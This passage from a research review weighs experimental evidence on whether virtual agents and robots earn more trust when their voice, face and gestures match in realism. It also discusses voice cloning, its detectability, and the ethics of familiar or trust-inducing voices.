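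One possible reason is that people discount sad news read in a sad voice because the reader seems to be trying to move them. A mismatched voice doesn't reinforce the story in that way. But it is harder to see why a cheerful account of an illness would inspire confidence, and the result needs to be replicated before anyone designs a newsreader around it. The experiment measured neither trust in the speaker nor persuasion.

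The effect of tone may be weaker for brief practical messages. Boye (2007), in *Developing Voices for Smart Homes*, recruited 40 people aged 27 to 76 over the internet. They heard a synthetic male voice announce, happily or sadly, that a household task had succeeded or failed, for example that the gas was off or that the alarm wouldn't start. Whether the emotion in the voice fitted the news didn't affect how suitable they found the message, perhaps because a householder mainly needs to know whether the gas is off. The sample was small, though, and suitability is a milder judgement than trust.

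### When an emotion contradicts what the agent has done

Matching does seem to matter when an agent expresses a feeling about its own conduct. *Study of the Importance of Adequacy to Robot Verbal and Non Verbal* (2012) had a robot apologise for bad advice or congratulate itself on good advice, with gestures that did or didn't fit. People judged the robot credible and sincere when the gesture fitted the words. They found it not credible when it congratulated itself with the wrong gesture, but disagreed with one another when it apologised with the wrong gesture. For one such apology gesture, their answers on credibility were spread almost evenly over the four options. The disagreement looks more like uncertainty about what the robot meant than distrust.

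Some behavioural evidence also comes from a negotiation game by Antos and colleagues, which Torre and colleagues summarise. People tended to choose computer partners whose emotional expressions fitted their actions. They also rated these partners more trustworthy, although all the partners used the same strategy. Choosing a partner is a form of reliance, so this is evidence about trust rather than persuasion. Players had good reason to care about a partner's expression because it could help them predict the partner's next move, whereas Kim's expression gave people no such help with the thermostat.

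### Newer faces and voices

Recent characters can produce facial expressions automatically, but improving the face or voice doesn't guarantee that they will match. In *Multimodal Integration Challenges in Emotionally Expressive Child Avatars for Training Applications* (2025), animated children looked more realistic with the sound off, especially when the voice had suggested the wrong age or emotion. Muting also removes any other fault in the voice, so mismatch may not explain all of the improvement. Du and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetically Expressive*, found that virtual reality improved people's impressions of natural combinations of gesture and voice but not of synthetic ones, making the gap between natural and synthetic more obvious.

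Broadbent, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Virtual humans’ facial expressions, gestures, and voices impact user empathy*, measured how well the cues seemed to fit but didn't create contradictory ones. Their 158 participants watched a virtual woman, Carina, tell six emotional stories. Her animation was either expressive or not, and her voice came from either a newer neural speech system or a standard one. Expressive animation made people feel more empathy for her. People thought the standard voice suited the frightening and sad stories better, and it drew more empathy for the sad story.

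People who thought Carina's animation and voice suited a story also tended to report more empathy. The direction of cause is unclear, because people moved by a story may rate its telling more generously. Carina's results support giving an agent suitable expressions, but they can't show how much harm a smile would do during a tragic story, because an inexpressive face is different from one that shows the wrong emotion.

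In *The voice in the machine*, Chong, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments, with 298 and 390 people, in which a customer service agent spoke in an enthusiastic or a calm voice and focused on either the customer's feelings or the task. People found the agent more believable when these cues were less alike, with an enthusiastic voice paired with a focus on the task, or a calm voice with a focus on feelings. These combinations also led people to prefer higher prices for the service.

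Chong and colleagues attribute this to customers wanting both warmth and competence. Each of the better combinations conveys one through the voice and the other through the conversation, while an agent that discusses someone's feelings in an enthusiastic voice shows plenty of warmth but less competence. None of these combinations is contradictory in the way Kim's angry praise was, since a person can be both enthusiastic and businesslike. A designer who made every cue as warm as possible for consistency could therefore end up with a less believable agent.

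## A health counsellor in twelve versions: matched cues or the best of each?

Parmar and colleagues varied the quality of the voice, movement and drawing of the health counsellor mentioned earlier. They expected matched cues to work best, but most of their results contradicted this. The version that changed participants' intentions most was also the one participants liked least.

### One counsellor, twelve ways

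The counsellor was an animated female character who spent about ten minutes urging people to appoint a health care proxy, the person who would make medical decisions for them if they no longer could. A physician helped write the script, and a trained health counsellor performed it on video in a mock session. The researchers based every version on that recording.

The twelve versions of the animated woman combined two voices, three kinds of movement and two drawing styles. The human voice was the real counsellor's own, and the synthetic one was a commercial voice called Katherine. In the still version, only her lips moved. In another, software took gestures and shifts of posture from a stock library and placed them where the real counsellor had moved, which is how most developers of such agents do it. In the third, an animator copied the real counsellor's movements from the video by hand.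 These were more varied and sometimes carried extra meaning, as when she held one hand lower than the other to contrast two things. One drawing style had realistic shading, and the other looked like a cartoon.

The 305 participants were Americans aged 19 to 73, recruited through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each met one version at home and chose replies from a menu. The researchers measured persuasion by having the counsellor ask participants, near the beginning and again at the end, to rate on a ten-point scale how willing they were to obtain a proxy.

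Parmar and colleagues predicted that people would respond best when voice, movement and drawing style were of similar quality. If they were right, the human voice should have had a bigger advantage with the hand-animated counsellor than with the still one.

### The human voice earned more trust

The counsellor scored 6.44 for trust with the human voice and 5.98 with the synthetic one, a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations. People also rated her information as more credible with the human voice (5.84 against 5.48). Parmar and colleagues give a p-value below .01 for the credibility difference, but their test statistic corresponds to about .04, so the evidence is a little weaker than they report.

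Both are main effects of voice. The researchers report no interaction between the cues in their effects on trust, credibility, general satisfaction with the counsellor or persuasion. As far as they could tell, the human voice helped a counsellor who stood still about as much as one who moved naturally.

The one reported interaction runs against the consistency hypothesis, because the synthetic voice was rated highest when paired with the movements furthest above it in quality. People rated the quality of that voice at 3.92 when the counsellor had hand-animated movements, but at only 3.01 with library gestures and 3.08 when she was still. (The human voice averaged 5.85.) People also thought the counsellor moved better when she had the human voice. A company that can afford to improve only one cue may therefore slightly improve people's impression of the others too.

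The drawing styles add little to the test of matching. People did not find the realistic style any more realistic than the cartoon, so pairing the cartoon with a human voice can't have created much of a mismatch. But they did think the cartoon woman suited the job better (5.44 against 5.04). An earlier study by Ring and colleagues had found the opposite for medical counselling.

It is also unclear what counts as a match for a figure who only moves her lips. Her stillness is poor animation, but sitting still while talking isn't machine-like behaviour. The prediction makes more sense for the library gestures, which people tend to find repetitive and robotic, so they should suit a robotic voice. The trust ratings showed no sign of this either.

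### The still counsellor persuaded most

Average intention rose from 7.35 to 7.88 over the conversation. Neither the voice nor the drawing style detectably affected this increase, but movement did.

| | Still | Library gestures | Hand-animated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of movement | 2.91 | 3.52 | 4.18 |
| Satisfaction with the counsellor | 4.44 | 4.96 | 5.08 |
| Suited to the job | 4.61 | 5.59 | 5.43 |
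| Credibility of the information | 5.38 | 5.86 | not given |
| Rise in intention | 1.35 | −0.04 | 0.41 |

People thought the still counsellor moved worst and suited the job least, and they found her information less credible than that of the counsellor with library gestures. Yet intentions rose by 1.35 points among people who saw the still counsellor and did not rise among those who saw library gestures.

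Parmar and colleagues conclude that their results support the maximisation hypothesis, because the cues acted mostly independently. That conclusion is fair for trust and credibility. But the hypothesis also holds that each cue should be as good as possible. For persuasion, their main outcome, the crudest movement worked best and the best voice had no measurable effect, which neither hypothesis predicted.

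The researchers attribute this to distraction. In a short talk full of new information, people have to follow the argument to be persuaded by it, and a gesturing figure may draw their attention away. The researchers also cite the fact that the hand-animated counsellor persuaded people better than the one with library gestures, since its movements were more natural and so presumably less distracting.

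This further support is doubtful. The researchers describe the difference between the two moving counsellors, 0.41 against −0.04, as clearly significant, but a simple calculation from the published averages and standard deviations gives a p-value of around .1. Their adjustment for computer literacy could explain some of the discrepancy, but computer literacy was only weakly related to persuasion (a correlation of −0.178). The still counsellor's lead over both others is still significant under the same calculation.

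The study also did not test what participants had understood or remembered. If the gestures distracted people, those who saw them should have known less about proxies afterwards, which a short quiz would have shown.

Another possible explanation is that people's first answers may have differed between versions. The counsellor asked for the first answer herself, so people had already seen her when they gave it. A lively counsellor might have drawn a more willing first answer, leaving less room on the scale for a rise. Everyone could then have finished at much the same level, and the still counsellor would only appear more persuasive. The article doesn't give the first answers separately for each version, so this remains a guess.

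The article's participant counts for the twelve versions, which range from 19 to 35, add up to 319 rather than 305. Judging by its degrees of freedom, the analysis of persuasion seems to have included only about 233 people, and the article does not explain what happened to the rest. If more people dropped out of some versions than others, the comparison would be less reliable.

Even if the result is right, it concerns only what people told a cartoon counsellor they would do. Parmar and colleagues acknowledge that the decision was probably not personally relevant to most participants, and that they did not check whether anyone obtained a proxy. They suggest that an agent should move less when persuasion matters most. This is plausible, but their motionless counsellor stayed that way throughout, so the experiment did not test this. An agent that gestured for nine minutes and then froze to make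 its main point might be more distracting than one that kept gesturing.

The near-zero correlation between trust and persuasion is more convincing. With this many participants, the true correlation is unlikely to exceed about 0.14, so trust probably explains no more than 2% of the differences in how far people's intentions moved. A talk that gives reasons may depend less on trust than one that asks people to take the speaker's word.

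### Adding empathy

*Designing empathic virtual agents* (Parmar, Olafsson and colleagues, 2022) reports a second study alongside this one, with three versions of the counsellor. One showed no empathy, one expressed it only in words, and one expressed it through her words, her face and behaviour that signals closeness. The words-only version is a mild mismatch, because the counsellor says something sympathetic but her face doesn't change.

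People had a better impression of the counsellor when her empathy was strong and consistent, but the researchers concluded that such empathy might interfere with forming a trusting bond. Perhaps people took sympathetic words as good manners but thought a computer program that looked concerned was pretending. The result does not fit the expectation that a more consistent agent will be more trusted as well as better liked. It also differs from the first study, where the human voice improved both satisfaction and trust.

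### Better voices don't necessarily persuade

Stern and colleagues had also found no effect of voice on persuasion in 1999, using voices alone. They asked 193 people for their views on an issue, played them an argument about it, and then asked for their views again. Some heard a tape of a human voice, some a high-quality speech synthesiser called DECtalk Express, and some a cheaper one called Monologue.

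People preferred the human voice and its speaker to the synthetic ones, but thought no better of the message. If the groups were of equal size, the experiment could easily have missed a difference in persuasion of less than about 0.4 standard deviations between the human and synthetic voices. The study can't test matching, but it bears on the maximisation hypothesis, because choosing the best voice may make people like the speaker more without making the message more persuasive.

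Gong and Nass's book reviews are an exception, probably because students found the synthetic voice hard to follow. A better voice may persuade mainly by being easier to follow. Once speech is clear enough to understand, further improvements might change only how people feel about the speaker.

With better faces, too, how people rate a character can differ from how willing they are to follow its advice. *The doctor's digital double* cites an earlier experiment in which people found an animated character eerier, less attractive and less human than the real person it copied, but were just as willing to follow its advice.

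A small experiment on voices found a different split, between how people felt and how well they did. Gong and Lai (2001), in *Shall We Mix Synthetic Speech and Human Speech?*, studied a telephone assistant that managed email and appointments. Companies commonly recorded a person for fixed prompts and used a synthetic voice for whatever they could not record in advance, such as the text of an email. This creates a mismatch between one sentence and the next rather than between a face and a voice. Gong and Lai compared this mixture with an assistant that used the synthetic voice for everything.

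The 24 users did the same kinds of task with one version or the other. Those who heard only the synthetic voice did significantly better, but those who heard the mixture thought they had done better and liked the assistant more. Choosing a version by users' opinions would therefore have meant choosing the one with which they handled their email less well.

The performance result supports consistency and the attitudes support maximisation, but with about a dozen people in each group, neither result is secure. No version used a human voice throughout, so users may have preferred the mixed version simply because they heard a human some of the time. People also get better at understanding a synthetic voice with practice, and those who heard only that voice had more practice. That would give the consistent version an advantage in performance even if switching between voices did no harm.

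### Natural gestures for a synthetic voice

Ferstl and colleagues tested matching more directly in 2021. They reasoned that stiff, less frequent gestures might suit a synthetic voice better than natural gestures, because the voice lacks the changing emphasis of real speech. An earlier experiment by Ondras and colleagues provided some evidence for this. They used Pepper, a white plastic robot with a humanlike upper body, and people thought machine-like movements fitted synthetic speech better than natural ones did.

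The researchers started with recordings of one man talking without a script. They played either his own voice or a synthetic voice reading the same words, adjusted by hand to keep the original timing. The figure on the screen was either a detailed model of a man, made from a 3D scan, or a mouthless robot whose eyes flashed as it spoke.

The counsellor had four styles of movement. The most natural reproduced everything the man had done. The second kept his arm and hand movements but used stock animation for the rest of the body. The third, a robotic style, kept only the main part of each gesture, and software filled in the movements between. The fourth was the robotic style with every other gesture removed.

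Twenty people watched 15-second clips of all sixteen combinations and rated how appropriate the gestures were for the speech. Another twenty rated how pleasant and humanlike the figure seemed. The real voice and the most natural movement scored highest on all three ratings, including appropriateness. Pairing the synthetic voice with robotic gestures did not improve its ratings, and removing half of the gestures made them seem less appropriate for the speech.

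The participants may, however, have understood "appropriate" differently from the researchers, as meaning that a gesture comes on the right word and illustrates what the speaker means. The man's own gestures did this by definition, and the synthetic speech kept his timing. The robotic styles disrupted some of this fit, whichever voice was used. So the ratings are good evidence that people want gestures to fit the words, but weaker evidence about whether they mind a difference in realism.

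Seeing every version probably also encouraged people to compare quality. Someone who has just heard a man talk naturally will rate the synthetic voice that follows lower, whereas people who meet a single agent in ordinary use have no better version to compare it with. The script was also particularly bad for a synthetic voice, because it was full of the hesitations and repetitions of unrehearsed speech. Ferstl and colleagues suggest that these stand out more in a synthetic voice and that a tidier script might have reduced its disadvantage.

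People liked the robot more than the scanned man and thought it just as humanlike, so a more realistic appearance wasn't always better. The uncanny valley could explain this, but the scanned man also had imperfect lip movements, which the mouthless robot couldn't have, and the robot's design may have been charming in itself. Seven of the man's eight combinations of voice and movement included something artificial. In the eighth, with his real voice and full natural movement, he seemed about as likeable as the robot.

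The safer reading of that last detail is that people liked this robot better in general. Only the man seemed to need a natural voice and natural movement, which looks like a matching effect, but the interaction was not significant. Under either reading, the artificial figure is the better partner for a synthetic voice if the human figure has no advantage of its own or is less popular.

Du and colleagues ran a similar comparison four years later with newer technology. Their 219 participants watched an animated man or woman give one-minute monologues. The gestures were either recorded or computer-generated, and the voice was either recorded or generated by ElevenLabs, a company known for realistic synthetic speech. Each person saw only one of the four combinations of gestures and voice, so the objection about comparing versions doesn't apply. About half watched on a screen and the rest in virtual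 reality.

The wholly synthetic character did not reliably do better than either mixed character on any measure, though it should have beaten at least one of them if matching mattered most. Synthetic gestures seemed to fit a synthetic voice no better than a real one. People also found both mixed characters more humanlike than the wholly synthetic one, and understood the character's feelings better when synthetic gestures came with a real voice. Having one natural cue often helped nearly as much as having two.

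Du and colleagues analysed the four combinations as a list rather than as two crossed factors, so they did not calculate the interaction between gesture and voice. Their results still answer the designer's question fairly well, because the question is which combination to choose. The answer may differ in virtual reality, where natural gestures fitted the real voice better than the ElevenLabs voice. On a screen, they seemed to fit both voices about equally well. The researchers tested the virtual reality users in a laboratory and the others online, so the groups differed in more than the display. They did not ask either group about trust or try to persuade anyone.

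### Why these results differ from the interviews

Students in Gong and Nass's experiment trusted a crude animated head less when it spoke with a real man's voice than with a synthetic one, whereas participants in Parmar and colleagues' experiment trusted an animated woman more when she had a real voice. These results directly conflict, and four differences between the experiments might explain why.

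One difference is the agent's task. Gong and Nass's interviewer asked intimate questions, whereas the counsellor, like the presenter in their book-review study, gave people a lot to take in. The human voice also did better in the book-review study, which didn't measure trust. The counsellor's results suggest that when people mainly listen, the better voice can improve both trust and understanding.

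Not every task involving advice works this way. In *Effect of a Virtual Agent's Appearance and Voice on Uncanny Valley* (2024), Alimardani and colleagues asked people to judge the emotions shown by faces, with recommendations from an agent whose appearance and voice were each either humanlike or robotic. A mismatch between the two affected how humanlike the agent seemed but not how much people trusted it, even when the researchers measured trust by how far people followed its recommendations. People can judge a facial expression for themselves, so they may not care much who else offers an opinion.

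The figures also differed. One of Gong and Nass's two faces was a real actor's, but all twelve of Parmar and colleagues' counsellors were animated, and so were the figures in the experiments by Ferstl and Du. These later experiments therefore tested only one of the two obvious realism mismatches, an artificial figure with a human voice, and not a filmed person with a synthetic voice. People used to cartoons and video games may no longer notice anything odd about an animated character with an actor's voice. The case for making each cue as good as possible is therefore stronger for animated characters than for a real person's face.

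Parmar and colleagues probably had enough statistical power to detect a benefit of matching as large as the one in Gong and Nass's interviews, where matching raised trust by roughly 0.8 standard deviations. Each version of the counsellor had only about 25 people, but each comparison pools several versions. In a crossed design with equal groups, a benefit of matching is as easy to detect as a benefit of the same size from a better voice. The comparison between the still and hand-animated counsellors, with about 200 people, had an 80% chance of detecting an effect half as large as the one in the interviews. Researchers often miss interactions because the effects are small, and Parmar and colleagues could have missed a small benefit of matching.

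Statistical power matters more for the smaller studies. *Trust in virtual agents* reports that the voice had a negligible effect on trust, which seems to contradict the counsellor's results. But with only 27 participants, that experiment could easily have missed a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, the size of the human voice's effect in the counsellor study. With groups of 20, Ferstl and colleagues found that people strongly preferred a real voice, but they couldn't rule out a modest effect of matching as well.

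How far apart the cues are in realism may matter most. A mismatch is presumably easier to notice when the gap is as wide as Gong and Nass's, and in several later experiments it was narrower. In *Exploring the Appearance and Voice Mismatch of Virtual Characters* (2023), Choi, Koilias and colleagues had 21 students solve jigsaw puzzles in virtual reality beside a human or robot character. The students liked the characters more and felt safer with them when they had the "human" voice, and the researchers concluded that a robot body could benefit from one. But the "human" voice was a commercial synthetic voice speaking in a cheerful style, and the "robot" voice was the same speech with an echo, a lower pitch and a slower tempo. The "matched" robot therefore had a deliberately damaged version of the good synthetic voice given to the "mismatched" one.

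## Humanlike voices in smart speakers, robots and AI avatars

In *Talking body*, Haresamudram, Torre and colleagues (2024) made a "robot" voice by distorting a better one, as Choi and colleagues did, but they also tested three other voices and recruited hundreds of people. A more humanlike voice made their travel assistant seem more human and more likeable. Neither its voice nor its body had a clear effect on trust.

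### A travel assistant with two bodies

The assistant, Otto, was either a smart speaker with pulsing lights or a humanoid robot whose eyes and mouth lit up when it spoke. The researchers paired each body with one of four male voices: a real man's, an edited version of the same recording, a modern commercial voice from NaturalReader, and an older one that Apple supplies with its computers. They recruited 800 people online, 100 for each combination of body and voice. Each person watched a three-minute video in which Otto successfully helped a woman plan a vacation.

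The researchers edited the man's voice to sound robotic, but 32 of the 195 people who heard the edited voice complained that it was unclear, weird or unpleasant. The main analysis therefore left this voice out and covered about 600 people.

Participants rated trust on two scales. One asked about the qualities of a trustworthy person (competence, benevolence and integrity), and the other about those of a dependable machine (functionality, helpfulness and reliability). The published test statistics imply that voice and body explained roughly these shares of the variation in ratings:

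| Rating | Explained by voice | Explained by body |
|---|---|---|
| Humanlike | 13% | 1% |
| Lifelike | 8% | 0.2% |
| Likeable | 2% | 0.1% |
| Safe | 1.1% | 0% |
| Trustworthy as a machine | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| Trustworthy as a person | 0.4% | 0% |
| Intelligent | 0.4% | 0% |

The voice mattered more than the body on every measure. People liked the older Apple voice less than the other two, but they liked NaturalReader's as much as the real man's. The body significantly affected only how human Otto seemed, with the smart speaker scoring slightly higher than the robot. Haresamudram and colleagues suggest that a humanlike body raises expectations that the robot fails to meet. The speaker's higher score may depend on the robot or on the use of video, since Luo and colleagues found in 2023 that a robot with a voice seemed more human than a voice alone.

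Voice had almost the same size of effect on perceived safety as on trust in Otto as a machine, but only the effect on safety was statistically significant (p = .036, against p = .051 for trust). The finding that voice affects perception but not trust is therefore not clear-cut. Voice may well have had a small effect on trust, though a large one is unlikely given the number of participants.

Voice and body did not interact on any measure. With nearly 100 people for each version, the experiment would almost certainly have detected a benefit of matching as large as the one in Gong and Nass's interviews. However, it is hard to say which versions were matched, because a smart speaker has no face that could mismatch its voice, and a robot with a glowing mouth is not a human body. The voices people preferred for the speaker also suited the robot, which favours the maximisation hypothesis for these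 two machines, but the results don't show what happens with a human face.

Otto's success may explain why trust varied so little. Someone choosing a travel assistant cares mainly about whether it books the right trip, and all the versions did. The participants were also watching Otto book someone else's vacation, so a mistake would not have affected them. Haresamudram and colleagues suggest that the ability to speak may also protect trust, whatever the voice sounds like. They cite an experiment by Krantz and colleagues in which people lost trust in a silent robot when it made mistakes, but not in a speaking robot that made mistakes.

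### Voices for different jobs

In *Robot Voices in Daily Life* (Schreibelmayr and Mara, 2022), 163 people in an Austrian laboratory listened to a talk of just over two minutes about the history and workings of robots. The researchers told them that the speaker was a new service robot. Each person heard one of five female voices and rated it from 1 to 5.

| Voice | Humanlike | Eerie | Pleasant |
|---|---|---|---|
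| Real woman | 3.85 | 2.14 | 4.06 |
| Amazon text-to-speech | 2.19 | 2.41 | 3.15 |
| Older Microsoft text-to-speech | 1.99 | 2.82 | 2.64 |
| Amazon voice with raised pitch | 1.65 | 3.32 | 1.90 |
| Amazon voice with metallic echo | 1.52 | 3.45 | 2.16 |

Listeners found the real woman's voice the least eerie, although it was the worst match for a robot. If a conflict between what people hear and what they know were enough to cause eeriness, her voice should have been the eeriest. This isn't a strict test, because a few listeners doubted that the voice belonged to a robot and so may have felt no conflict. Listeners also rated her voice well short of the maximum for human-likeness, perhaps because the researchers had removed the sound of her breathing.

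The listeners then rated how far they would accept the robot in six kinds of work. Averaged over the voices, acceptance was highest for information and navigation (4.07 out of 5) and business and finance (3.46), and much lower for care (1.98) and companionship (1.68). People who found the voice more humanlike tended to be more accepting of the robot in all six settings, with correlations ranging from 0.22 for navigation to 0.39 for care. The difference between these correlations is too uncertain to show that a humanlike voice matters more in care. Schreibelmayr and Mara also point out that the more humanlike voices sounded more female, which could have made them seem better suited to caring.

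All the listeners heard the same talk and only imagined the jobs, so the experiment can't show how they would respond to a machine with a metallic voice that was helping them out of bed. Acceptance is also different from trust, since a driver may like a navigation system's voice and still check the route.

### A trustworthy voice and a partner who cheats

A voice can also conflict with how the speaker behaves. Torre, Goslin and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Trust in artificial voices* with an investment game, which measures trust by how much money players invest. In each of 20 rounds, a player had £8 and chose how much to give a computer partner. The game tripled that amount, and the partner returned some of it. A generous partner always returned more than the player had invested, and a mean one always returned less.

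Before each decision, the player heard the partner speak. Some partners had the standard accent of southern England, which people in earlier surveys had tended to trust. Others had a Liverpool accent in the first experiment (44 players) or a Birmingham accent in the second (108 players), both of which earlier surveys had associated with lower trust. The table gives the average investments in pounds from both experiments and from a follow-up, *The irrepressible influence of vocal stereotypes on trust* (Torre, White and Goslin, 2024).

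| Comparison | Generous, standard accent | Generous, regional accent | Mean, standard accent | Mean, regional accent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liverpool, 2018 | 6.34 | 5.30 | 2.14 | 3.06 |
| Birmingham, 2018 | 5.81 | 5.46 | 3.05 | 3.56 |
| Birmingham, 2024 | 6.29 | 6.29 | 2.72 | 2.09 |

In a 2018 study, players invested more in a generous partner when it had a standard accent, but more in a stingy partner when it had a regional accent. The researchers call this a congruency effect. Players may have punished a partner who sounded trustworthy and then cheated, and stayed wary of one who sounded untrustworthy but paid well.

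In a third experiment, 120 people played with a small humanoid robot that spoke in either a woman's natural voice or an artificial-sounding version of it with flattened pitch. People gave the generous robot slightly more money when it had the artificial voice, though the difference was not quite significant. They gave the mean robot more when it had the natural voice, but only in the later rounds. This would be a congruency effect only if the artificial voice sounded more trustworthy at first, and the paper reports no ratings of first impressions to confirm that it did. The same explanation could also fit the opposite results, if the natural voice were assumed to sound more trustworthy.

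The 2024 follow-up used four accents, twelve female speakers and 84 players. A mean partner with a Birmingham accent got less from players than one with the standard accent, the reverse of the earlier result. The researchers suggest that the Birmingham speakers may have sounded trustworthy at first, so players punished them for cheating. But the same players later rated other speakers and found the Birmingham accent the least trustworthy of the four, so the congruency effect is doubtful.

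The follow-up gives better evidence that an accent can keep affecting trust after it has stopped being useful information. Players invested an average of £4.55 with the standard accent and between £4.14 and £4.26 with the others, and the difference showed no sign of fading over 20 rounds. The partner's behaviour mattered about ten times as much, so players did respond to the evidence, but they also invested slightly more with partners whose accent had nothing to do with how much money they would return.

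### Can people still hear the difference?

Most of the experiments with synthetic voices depended on listeners noticing that the voice was artificial, which has become much harder. In January 2024, an estimated tens of thousands of people received a call in which a synthetic version of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in New Hampshire's primary. A man had charged $150 to make the recording with ElevenLabs' software.

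*People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) used the same company's software to clone the voices of 220 people from two short recordings of each. When 300 listeners judged single clips, they identified 60.8% of the clones as artificial and 67.4% of the real voices as real. Guessing would give 50%.

Another 304 listeners heard pairs of clips and decided whether the same person was speaking. They judged a clone and its original to be the same person about 80% of the time, but rarely did so for two different people with similar voices. The clones were evidently more convincing as copies of a particular person's voice than as real human speech.

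Listeners judged longer and unscripted clips more accurately. The clips averaged only about five seconds, so people may do better in a real conversation. But Barrington and colleagues had told these 300 listeners to expect artificial voices, a warning people don't get when they answer the phone.

In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025), two groups of 50 people rated human and AI-generated voices reading single sentences. Voice clones could sound as real as human recordings, but not more real. The researchers had predicted that AI-generated voices would sound less trustworthy than human ones, but some sounded more trustworthy. Participants rated the voices before learning that some were artificial, so the ratings reflect how the voices sounded rather than opinions about machines.

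The comparison was a little unfair to the humans, because Lavan and colleagues had removed breaths and hesitations from all the recordings. How a person speaks also matters. Maltezou Papastylianou and colleagues found that synthetic voices sounded more trustworthy than people speaking neutrally, but less trustworthy than people trying to sound trustworthy.

Lavan's listeners took part in October 2024, and Barrington's paper appeared in March 2025. AI voices from late 2026 are probably harder to detect than the ones these studies tested.

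### The mismatches that remain

Synthetic speech that passes for human should no longer clash with a human face, and replacing it with a recording should make little difference. But such speech could create a mismatch in a robot. The old tinny voice suited the robot, while the new one makes it resemble Mitchell's robot with the human voice, which viewers found eerie. The mismatch doesn't always reduce trust, since people didn't trust Otto's robot body less when it had the modern voice.

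Even a perfectly natural voice can be mismatched in other ways. It may not fit the face, as when a well-known person speaks with a stranger's voice or an elderly face speaks with a child's. Its manner can be wrong for the message, such as a cheerful tone for bad news, or for the job, such as an intimate whisper from a bank's assistant. The lips can also lag behind the words.

These mismatches may even become easier to notice as voices improve. People can excuse a crude voice for not expressing concern because it can't express any emotion, but they don't have that reason to excuse a voice that sounds human. Nobody has tested this directly, but it is a reason not to assume that better speech will make all mismatches harmless.

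### Familiar voices and faces

Voice cloning lets a company give an agent the voice of someone its users know. Two studies in *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* (Kuch, van Lier and colleagues, 2026) found little sign that trust in that person carries over to the agent.

Participants first rated someone they knew, from memory. They then watched a virtual character speak with a clone of that person's voice and with a clone of a stranger's. The researchers measured how much the ratings of the character differed from those of the person. If people transferred their impression of the person to the character, the difference should have been smaller with the familiar voice.

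In the first study, 17 students rated their lecturer. The familiar voice brought the character closer to the lecturer in likeability and agreeableness. For likeability, the average distance fell from 2.56 to 1.96 points on a seven-point scale. In the second study, 65 people rated a social media creator they followed, and neither effect appeared. Only the distance for extraversion was smaller with the familiar voice, at 1.02 points compared with 1.19. This study tested eight qualities separately, so even if the voice had no effect, there would be about a one in three chance of at least one significant result, assuming the tests were independent.

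The second study also measured trust and found no significant transfer of trust from creator to character. It did not test whether familiar voices make people more trusting on average, since a follower's distrust of a creator carrying over to the character would also count as transfer.

Kuch and colleagues advise designers that a poor fit between voice and appearance can override the familiarity of a voice. This is a conjecture, because they did not vary the fit in their experiment. Their main support is participants' comments, in which three mentioned a mismatch with the familiar voice and one with the unfamiliar voice. Complaints about the character's stiff face were much more common, and about as frequent with either voice.

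Another experiment had a more positive result for familiarity. Yang, Guo and Mousas (2026), in *Exploring Familiarity and Knowledgeability in Conversational Virtual Agents*, had people meet two agents in virtual reality. One looked and sounded like a game development professor they knew, and the other looked generic. According to Purdue Polytechnic's *Polytechnic researchers find ‘familiar’ AI-powered virtual agents trusted more*, participants found the familiar agent more trustworthy, likeable and knowledgeable, although both agents had the same knowledge of game development.

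The two experiments don't contradict each other, because Kuch's characters copied only a voice, while the agent in virtual reality copied the professor's appearance as well. Yang and colleagues changed voice and appearance together, so their experiment can't show whether a familiar voice needs a matching face or whether the face alone is enough. The professor was also an expert on games, and participants may have trusted the agent because it reminded them of someone who knows the subject. A familiar person without that knowledge might not have had the same effect.

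*What Makes a Virtual Celebrity Agent Trustworthy in VR?* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) varied face and voice separately. The study used versions of Sheldon Cooper, a character from the television comedy *The Big Bang Theory*, with three visual styles and either a cloned or an ordinary synthetic voice. The visual style affected how much the 30 participants trusted Sheldon, while the type of voice affected only how realistic and familiar he seemed.

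With Otto, the travel assistant, the voice mattered more than the body. The difference from Sheldon may reflect what the researchers varied, since Otto's voices ranged from an old computer voice to a real man's, while both of Sheldon's were artificial. Asking whether voice generally matters more than appearance is probably not useful, because the answer depends on how much the voices and the faces differ.

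Some direct evidence supports matching an agent's identity across cues. Guo and colleagues (2024) had people collaborate in virtual reality with characters that resembled them to different degrees. They found an interaction effect: the characters were more believable when their resemblance in appearance matched their resemblance in voice. But believability here describes the character, not whether the character is right.

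### Trust that an agent hasn't earned

Matching an agent's cues, or making them familiar, can increase trust without making the agent any more reliable. Yang's two agents had the same knowledge, so users' greater trust in one of them was not evidence that its answers were better. Guo, one of the researchers, suggests in the Purdue Polytechnic announcement that familiar agents could help in education, healthcare and finance, where they might support people's confidence in recommendations. This is a benefit if the recommendations are good, but a familiar face could also lead a patient to follow bad advice that they would have rejected from a stranger.

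Kuch and colleagues discuss familiar voices as a possible "dark pattern", a design that covertly persuades people to act in the designer's interest rather than their own. Their weak results make this less worrying for animated characters but leave the question open for telephone calls. They mention work on scams in which familiar voices stayed persuasive despite technical flaws, in emotionally charged situations where listeners had only the voice to judge by. They advise against using familiar voices by default, or at all without the speaker's explicit consent. They make an exception for people who have lost their speech and want a voice they can identify with.

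Designing for trust can also reinforce prejudice. Maltezou Papastylianou and colleagues found that listeners of every ethnic group rated white speakers as more trustworthy than Black or South Asian speakers. A company that chose the highest-scoring voice would build that bias into its product. Choosing the standard English accent would similarly exploit the small bonus that players gave it in the investment game.

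There is still a good case for coherent design. A voice that fits the face and the situation is more pleasant and doesn't distract people from what the agent is telling them. Matching can also give people an honest impression of the agent. In 2018, Torre and her colleagues recommended that designers choose a machine's voice with its likely behavior in mind, and gave the example of a navigation system that sometimes sends drivers the wrong way. A less authoritative voice might annoy drivers less when this happens. It might also lead them to check the route, which is a better reason to choose it. On this view, it matters most that an agent's apparent reliability matches its actual reliability.

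The argument for keeping machines recognisable is that people need to know when they are dealing with one to decide how far to rely on it. Schreibelmayr and Mara cite ethics guidelines that require conversational agents to identify themselves as machines. They add that talking machines may need to be designed to make this clear, even if users would welcome a more human voice. An audibly artificial voice reminds listeners throughout a call that they are talking to a machine, whereas an announcement at the start is easy to miss or forget. A visible sign can do the same on a screen.

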